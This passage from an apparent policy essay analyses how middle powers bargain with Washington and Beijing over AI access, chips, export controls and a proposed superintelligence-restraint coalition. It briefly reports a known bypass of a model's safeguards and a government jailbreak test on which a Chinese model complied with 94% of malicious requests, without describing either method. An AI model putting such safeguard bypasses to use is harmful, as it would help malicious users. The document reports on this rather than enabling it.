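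### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 the US government gave third states a sudden reason to look for another supplier. It ordered Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

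The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the weakness was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

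Days after the order, the Beijing company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model close to the frontier. Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48%, and Chinese state media contrasted American restrictions with Chinese openness, according to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner by the strategist Jake Sotiriadis. Zhipu almost certainly started building the model before the order, since training and testing one takes longer than a few days. But a government that wanted an alternative could download one almost immediately.

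The early reactions were mostly verbal. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) covered the European response under the heading "wake-up call". *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) reports that European and Canadian leaders worried that American rules could arbitrarily cut off their projects. In India, the suspension revived a debate about building domestic AI. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year and calls to embrace open-source models. The fund would amount to about 0.7% of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026.

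There is no documented case of a government replacing an American model with GLM-5.2 because of the order. Sotiriadis warns of such a shift and writes that governments "from Europe to the Gulf" increasingly want control over their own AI, but he names no state that switched. Some governments moved closer to Washington. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in late June, when the order was still in force or had only just ended, and India signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration in November. Humain built its September platform on a Chinese model, but it could have chosen it for its price or quality.

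Governments also had reasons to be wary of Chinese models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model with a common method of bypassing safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to the Washington Examiner article. The center belongs to a government that competes with China, so other countries may want to repeat the test, which they can do because the weights are public.

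The episode is a weak test of whether states would refuse restraint. It lasted less than three weeks, too short for most governments to replace a system they depend on. They could also switch to another American model, since the order didn't affect Anthropic's other models or those of its American competitors. And Washington wasn't asking anyone to give up AI. A long suspension of all the leading American models would be a much better test. The June episode did show that a third state can lose access overnight because of a dispute it has no part in, which gives it a reason to keep a copy of a good open model whatever it thinks of China.

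### Whether China would keep supplying

Chinese officials were probably already discussing limits on foreign access when Zhipu released GLM-5.2. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report from early July that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) adds that the talks covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that concern about American models such as Mythos had made China more protective of its own.

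This looks like the learning that Early describes among nuclear suppliers. A government willing to export a technology while it is second-rate may reconsider once it becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, or valuable enough to keep. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts warn tighter rules could follow as models such as GLM-5.2 close the gap with the frontier. If the analysts are right, Chinese supply is least certain for the models that third states would want most.

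Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that countries must "encourage open source and openness", and his next point was the need to keep AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Chinese leaders regularly pair development with security in this way, and concludes that Beijing hasn't yet decided how to balance them.

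In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover the deployment of restricted Chinese models on servers abroad, but not their use through a website, app or API, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). It would exempt technology already released as open source and simplify licensing for new open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad.

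Exports are therefore continuing, but Beijing would have more control over them. The draft would require a licence for downloadable weights, which no government can take back. It leaves alone services that a supplier can switch off, as Anthropic had to do in June. Beijing may only want to protect valuable technology, but a third state that relied on Chinese services would still face the kind of risk it had hoped to escape by leaving an American supplier.

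China's shortage of advanced chips limits what it can offer other countries besides open-weight models. Exporting many of them in 2025 would have meant taking chips from Chinese developers. Serving foreign users over the internet also ties up chips in Chinese data centres, whereas users of an open-weight model supply their own. The shortage therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to share model weights.

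The chip shortage could also slow the development of new models. Lim and Wen note that Moonshot produced Kimi K3 despite restricted access to the most advanced chips, so the shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from approaching the frontier. But if the November US restrictions keep these companies from renting American chips overseas, the gap between open and closed models may widen again.

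A Chinese decision to support restraint would change the third state's position more than any of this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group worked because Moscow and Washington both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even while they competed over almost everything else. Neither the United States nor China has yet shown a similar wish to stop the spread of frontier AI. Xi has promised to provide AI as an "international public good", and in September Trump dismissed warnings of human extinction as a "hoax", according to Lim and Wen. As long as neither does, a state that refuses an American request can probably download a good Chinese model, but it will have trouble finding enough chips outside the United States to build a better one.

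## How the two powers can weaken third states' bargaining position

A third state benefits from the rivalry between Washington and Beijing only while it can deal with both. Either power could refuse to cooperate with the state unless it breaks with the other, or threaten to withhold something the state badly needs. The two could also stop competing and make a joint demand, which would leave the state with nobody else to turn to.

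### The draft letter on exclusive membership

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partner countries to choose a side in AI. According to *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, carried in The Jerusalem Post, officials had addressed it to the 35 countries that signed the American statement on AI in June, a larger group than the members of Pax Silica. They warned that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described joining Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with membership of "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

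The drafters did not name China, but Kazakhstan was the only country Reuters knew of that had joined both Pax Silica and China's WAICO. Its AI minister had also signed the June statement, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*, so Kazakhstan was among the addressees. Brookings points out that the wording is broad enough to cover groups unconnected to Beijing. Japan or Germany might wonder whether a joint AI programme with other middle powers would count as "duplicative".

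Reuters could not find out when the department planned to send the letter, and the department refused to discuss "purportedly leaked internal documents". On 9 November the columnist Allen Alekeyev wrote in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026) that the letter had still not been sent, though a private letter could have gone unnoticed. But by autumn the department was publicly giving much the same warning.

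Kazakhstan kept working with both sides. In July, before the Reuters report, it had signed more than 70 commercial agreements with Chinese companies, with a stated value of over $15 billion, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026). Some concerned the Data Center Valley, where the American startup Firebird also plans to build. Four days after the report, the Kazakh and Chinese academies of sciences agreed to develop an AI platform for research, though they had presumably planned this earlier. President Tokayev later told Xinhua that AI should not become an instrument of "geopolitical confrontation and pressure", but did not mention the letter. On 2 October, Firebird's Kazakh company and two local partners signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American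 and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

Uzbekistan belongs to WAICO and wants more American technology. Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) quotes presidential aide Bobur Khodjaev as saying that American companies had the most advanced chips and models, while Chinese open models were much cheaper. "We would like to have access to both," he added.

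Neither government risked much, because Washington had not formally demanded anything. Kazakhstan did not endorse the San Francisco Declaration in November, but that may mean nothing, because Bureaucracy Times reports that the signing took place at a "Founders Retreat".

Expulsion from Pax Silica would do Kazakhstan little harm unless it also lost access to chips. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and the first started late because Kazakhstan was waiting for an American export licence, according to RUSI. An American demand to leave WAICO would be much harder for Kazakhstan to ignore if its next licence depended on it.

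Washington also wants uranium from Kazakhstan, which mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and was the source of 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors. But Washington could keep buying uranium while refusing to sell Kazakhstan chips. Asked in January about countries close to China, Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, distinguished between minerals and chipmaking. "Different issues raise different levels of sensitivity," he said, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). The more Washington treats the two separately, the less Kazakhstan can use its uranium to obtain chips.

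An ultimatum can also backfire. Suppose cooperation with the United States is worth 6 to a state and cooperation with China is worth 5. While the state can have both, it gets 11. If Washington insists on exclusivity, the state keeps 6 and gives up 5. But only one power can now have the state's cooperation, so both have a reason to bid for it. If China raises its offer by 2, to 7, the state will leave unless Washington adds more than 1. The state would still need a winning bid of 11 to be as well off as before, so it will usually prefer to keep both relationships.

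Domestic opposition can make a third state's exclusive commitment harder to secure. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against Pax Silica over a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government facing protests on that scale would want more in return for committing itself further.

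### When markets close

Even without an ultimatum, American and Chinese technology could stop working together. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) argues that hedging gives a country cheap and stable access to AI only as long as markets stay open and the country can combine products from different suppliers. (The paper's definition of hedging includes playing off, or making the powers compete to offer better terms.) If the world divides into blocs, a country that relied on both powers could lose access.

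Saudi Arabia's Humain, for example, has both American chips and a Chinese model. Washington could license chips only to buyers that promised not to run Chinese models on them, or a Chinese developer could write its software mainly for Huawei's chips. Either change would force Humain to choose between the American chips and the Chinese model, whatever organisations Saudi Arabia had joined.

Winter-Levy and Leicht also argue that nobody can stockpile AI like weapons or fuel, because each use depends on infrastructure that a foreign company controls. But a government can store open-weight models and run them itself. They are right that a stored model soon falls behind and that the chips running it eventually need replacing. A downloaded model therefore protects a state better against a sudden cutoff than against gradually losing access to newer models and chips.

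They thought a cut-off would do limited immediate damage, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces depended on frontier AI in February 2026. As more of them come to depend on it, the threat of a cut-off will grow stronger, so a state that expects to depend on foreign AI has a reason to settle the terms early.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends ways to keep several suppliers. Governments could refuse to buy systems that work only with one company's products, set money aside for switching suppliers in an emergency, and negotiate backup contracts in advance. Hedging this way takes skilled engineers, which is one reason Chatham House thinks it best suits countries such as Singapore and Japan. It also warns that buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers at once may make all of them suspicious.

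### A joint front on chips

Third states would lose far more if the two powers acted together. Moscow dropped its offer of a security promise to non-aligned states once the superpowers had agreed on a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Washington and Beijing agreed on the terms of AI restraint, a third state could not use one power's offer to get a better one from the other.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that such a coalition could succeed even if some countries stayed out. It is responding to a common objection that few countries would dare to join MIRI's draft agreement, because an outsider could build superintelligence while members held back. The team accepts much of this. A single reckless project could make everyone else's caution useless, and holdouts would be expensive to monitor. They could also attract researchers, give members somewhere to hide forbidden work,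 and undercut companies that had to pay for safety measures.

The team's answer depends mainly on the narrow supply chain for chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory. China is trying to reproduce each step, but progress is slow. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, a holdout would have nowhere to buy state-of-the-art chips and almost no chance of making them.

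Members would also monitor their own data centres so that holdouts could not rent computing power there. They would make it illegal for their citizens to fund, teach or otherwise help forbidden research anywhere.

Besides offering supervised computing power, richer members would give poorer ones technical help and share their costs, and the founders would do much of the early monitoring. Countries that stayed out would lose access to chips and some raw materials, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If a country outside the coalition moved towards superintelligence, the coalition would escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing or disabling hardware. A member that left would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its own clusters, and would face the same measures if it later moved towards superintelligence.

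This could affect how much the state gets for restraint. In the earlier example, an AI programme is worth 5 to the state. Suppose China first offers the state 3 to refuse an American request, but then joins the United States.

| What the powers do | Value of refusing | Least they must pay for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| China offers 3 for refusal | 8 | 8 |
| China stops bidding | 5 | 5 |
| Both deny chips, leaving a programme worth 1 | 1 | 1 |
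| They also impose a penalty of 2 for refusing | −1 | 0 |

In the last case the state joins without payment and is 5 worse off than if nobody had asked it for restraint.

### Would the coalition hold?

The team's strongest argument is about chips. Kemp found that 14 countries had learned to build uranium centrifuges with modest resources, whereas no country makes the best AI chips without foreign help. Denying countries chips should therefore work better than denying them centrifuge technology did.

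It would not remove the chips that countries already have. The team expects these to wear out or become obsolete, but that could take years. Suppose a holdout starts with 35,000 chips as fast as H100s and loses a tenth of them each year. After five years it would still have about 20,700, enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in eight weeks. Better algorithms might let it do more with each operation. The team thinks progress outside the coalition could cancel the members' advantage in computing power, though only after many years.

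The team therefore considers it vital that countries with many advanced chips join the coalition. It expects them to join because they depend on the United States or China for trade and technology, with sanctions in reserve if they refuse. These countries would have the most bargaining power while the coalition was forming, because it could not safely begin without them.

The team cites North Korea and Iran to show how the world can respond to countries that pursue dangerous technology, but North Korea built a bomb despite crippling sanctions. By the team's own reasoning, one such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Sanctions might deter most governments but fail to stop the most determined one. Sabotaging India or France, which have nuclear weapons, would also be far more dangerous than sabotaging Iran has been.

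It is also doubtful that Washington and Beijing could cooperate on restraint while competing for influence. Each would have to turn away customers it is now courting and trust the other to do the same. Reuters described the draft letter on exclusive membership as part of an effort to starve China of resources in the AI race. To cooperate with Beijing, the officials behind that letter would have to believe that China would refuse chips to a country that might offer minerals or diplomatic support in return.

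Each power's temptation to break joint denial would depend on the buyer. Suppose a frontier programme in a third state would do China 7 units of harm. If selling chips to a capable state made such a programme certain, China would sell only for influence worth more than 7 units. If a sale to a poorer country raised the chance of a programme by two percentage points, the expected harm to China would be only 0.14 units, and a small diplomatic gain could justify it. Fifty such sales would together do as much expected harm as the single sale to the capable state. Joint denial would probably hold best for the few countries near the frontier, while some sales would probably go ahead elsewhere.

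Suspicion could undermine it even there. If China believed that the United States was secretly supplying a country with chips, it would expect to lose influence by holding back, without securing the country's restraint. China would then do better to sell chips too.

The United States and China could still cooperate while competing for clients. The United States and the Soviet Union did so when they jointly restricted nuclear exports after India's 1974 test alarmed them both, and a serious AI accident might have a similar effect. Washington and Beijing might also agree on something narrower, such as denying third states large chip clusters while competing to sell them everything else. A third state would then get much less for its restraint, but it could still bargain over which power to align with.

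### Coercion over access to AI

One power acting alone can also use threats to win a third state's cooperation while offering less in return. According to Winter-Levy and Leicht, the United States reportedly suspended a technology deal with Britain in December 2025 because of a dispute over British food safety standards. Britain was their example of a country seeking ever closer ties with the American AI industry, but this alignment did not protect it from pressure on an unrelated subject. Aligning with one power can even make such pressure more effective, because the state may have fewer alternatives when the next demand comes.

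The two powers have used other kinds of dependence in the same way. Winter-Levy and Leicht write that Washington has exploited Europe's reliance on American military protection to win trade concessions and pressure Denmark over Greenland, and that China has repeatedly restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals. In the speech published by the Hudson Institute, Helberg complained that America's opponents used dependency "as a leash".

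In AI, clear cases are harder to find. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models was not an attempt to extract a concession, and the delay to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer may have been ordinary bureaucracy. Malaysia's retreat from Huawei's chips is a more likely example.

Third states that try to become less dependent may face more deliberate pressure. Brookings expects that Washington might respond to a joint middle-power AI programme by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening the terms of cloud contracts or using security ties to discourage members. It could also invoke Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Brookings recommends that the countries prepare by diversifying their suppliers and designing systems that can move between cloud providers.

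If Washington wanted third states to restrain their AI development, a reputation for coercion could make them less likely to agree. Suppose a state values what it would give up at 5 and the AI access Washington offers in return at 8. It should accept if it is sure of keeping that access. If it sees an even chance that Washington will cut it off over a later dispute, the offer is worth only 4 and it should refuse. It should accept only if it is at least 63% confident of keeping access. A government that has watched Britain lose a technology deal over food standards may not be that confident, especially since giving up its own AI programme would leave it with less to fall back on.

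Washington could therefore gain by limiting its freedom to coerce, as in the model by Clayton and colleagues. Winter-Levy and Leicht likewise advise the United States to stop using AI access aggressively and to negotiate trade deals that credibly commit both sides to lasting access. Threats remain useful against a state at least as long as it has no good alternative.

### Pooling purchases and supplies

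Third states could try to recover some bargaining power by acting together. Brookings proposes that Europe, Japan, South Korea and other middle powers make binding commitments to buy AI systems from one another, which would guarantee their companies customers. They could also buy advanced chips jointly and keep a reserve. This would aim to stop any one supplier or government from halting their most important systems. Brookings would focus on hospitals, power grids, railways and other services where it matters who operates the system and under whose laws.

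Chatham House sees pooling as valuable mainly as a defence, because members of a group are harder to isolate or coerce. It thinks small groups may coordinate more easily than the European Union. For example, Gulf states could use their energy resources to build shared computing infrastructure, and Nordic countries could invest together in data centres that benefit from a cool climate.

Any such group has to stop its members from making separate deals. Suppose five countries could each get chips on terms worth 4 if they bargained alone, or 6 if they bargained together. Washington could offer one of them 7 to leave. If the group then collapsed, Washington would give up 23 in total (7 + 4 × 4) instead of 30, and every member would want to leave first. A binding commitment prevents this if the penalty for breaking it is greater than the extra 1 a member would gain by leaving.

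This is hard even for European countries, which have shared institutions. France at first opposed the EU's entry into Pax Silica. Member states also disagree over where to build data centres, whose companies should lead and who should pay. Brookings estimates that a credible programme for middle powers would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. The EU could borrow more, but changes to its long-term budget require unanimity, opponents would probably challenge new joint borrowing in court, and repayment of its pandemic-era debt begins in 2028. The draft letter adds another obstacle because Washington might decide the programme is incompatible with Pax Silica.

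The same countries could also bargain together over restraint. If France, Japan and South Korea each refused to accept limits until all three had acceptable terms, the two powers could not win over the most willing one with small concessions and then pressure the others. But a government that feared its neighbours' AI programmes might accept restraint without much compensation, as many non-nuclear states did in 1968.

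### Dutch lithography and Korean memory

A country that controls an essential input may be able to bargain alone. Every advanced chip factory needs continuing access to ASML's machines and expertise, so the Netherlands does not use up its leverage in a single sale. Winter-Levy and Leicht contrast this with training data, which loses its bargaining value once a country has sold it or a company has copied it from the web. South Korea's position in memory chips is strong but less secure than the Netherlands' position, because the United States has a domestic supplier in Micron.

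An agreement on restraint would make the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea more important, because the coalition that MIRI's team proposes could not deny chips to holdouts without them. They could ask for a seat on the coalition's governing council, guaranteed access to AI or compensation for lost exports. If Washington and Beijing acted together, they would thus weaken most third states but give a few suppliers more bargaining power.

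Threatening to cut off supplies would be risky for third states. American export rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign companies make with American technology, so the Dutch government does not fully control what ASML can sell. South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American support for their security. An embargo would reduce the exporter's sales and give both powers a stronger reason to develop substitutes, as China is already trying to do. Asking for better terms in return for cooperation seems safer than threatening to withdraw it.

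A country can also lose such an asset through an ordinary business deal. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and many people at the time saw the sale as a sign of confidence in British AI. Chatham House now considers it a major strategic loss and recommends that governments acquire the power to block such takeovers.

### Verifying for both powers

Some third states might be valuable to Washington and Beijing as inspectors. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) starts from the problem that neither power can reliably check the other's AI capabilities or promises. Even full access to a model's parameters may not reveal why it behaves as it does, so oversight increasingly depends on procedures such as audits, certification and disclosure. Drug regulators do something similar when they approve a medicine based on clinical trials without fully understanding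 how it works.

Tran argues that countries with technical ability, credible institutions and ties to both powers can gain influence by running such procedures. Tran calls them technological swing states and uses South Korea, Singapore and India as cases. These states have three strategies open to them, according to Tran: delaying commitments, aligning with each power only on selected issues, and mediating between the two powers' different rules.

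An agreement on restraint would need inspectors to count chips and check what large clusters were running, and Washington might admit Singaporean engineers to an American data centre more readily than Chinese ones. Reliable inspections would also reduce the suspicion that could break up a joint denial of chips, so both powers would have a reason to reward the inspectors' country, perhaps with training, equipment and a permanent say in how the agreement works.

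Both powers would also worry that an inspector who sees enough to detect cheating may learn secrets the other power wants. None of Tran's three countries is obviously neutral. South Korea is an American ally, Singapore helped found Pax Silica, and India has fought a war with China. A team drawn from several countries would be harder to influence, but its members would still need enough experience with frontier AI to recognise a well-hidden violation, and few engineers outside the United States and China have it.

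A verifier would also have to stop playing the powers off against each other. If Singapore hinted that its findings might depend on which power offered more, neither would have any use for them. Singapore could negotiate its fee and role before inspections began, but after that its value as a verifier would depend on both powers believing that it had nothing to gain from a particular result.
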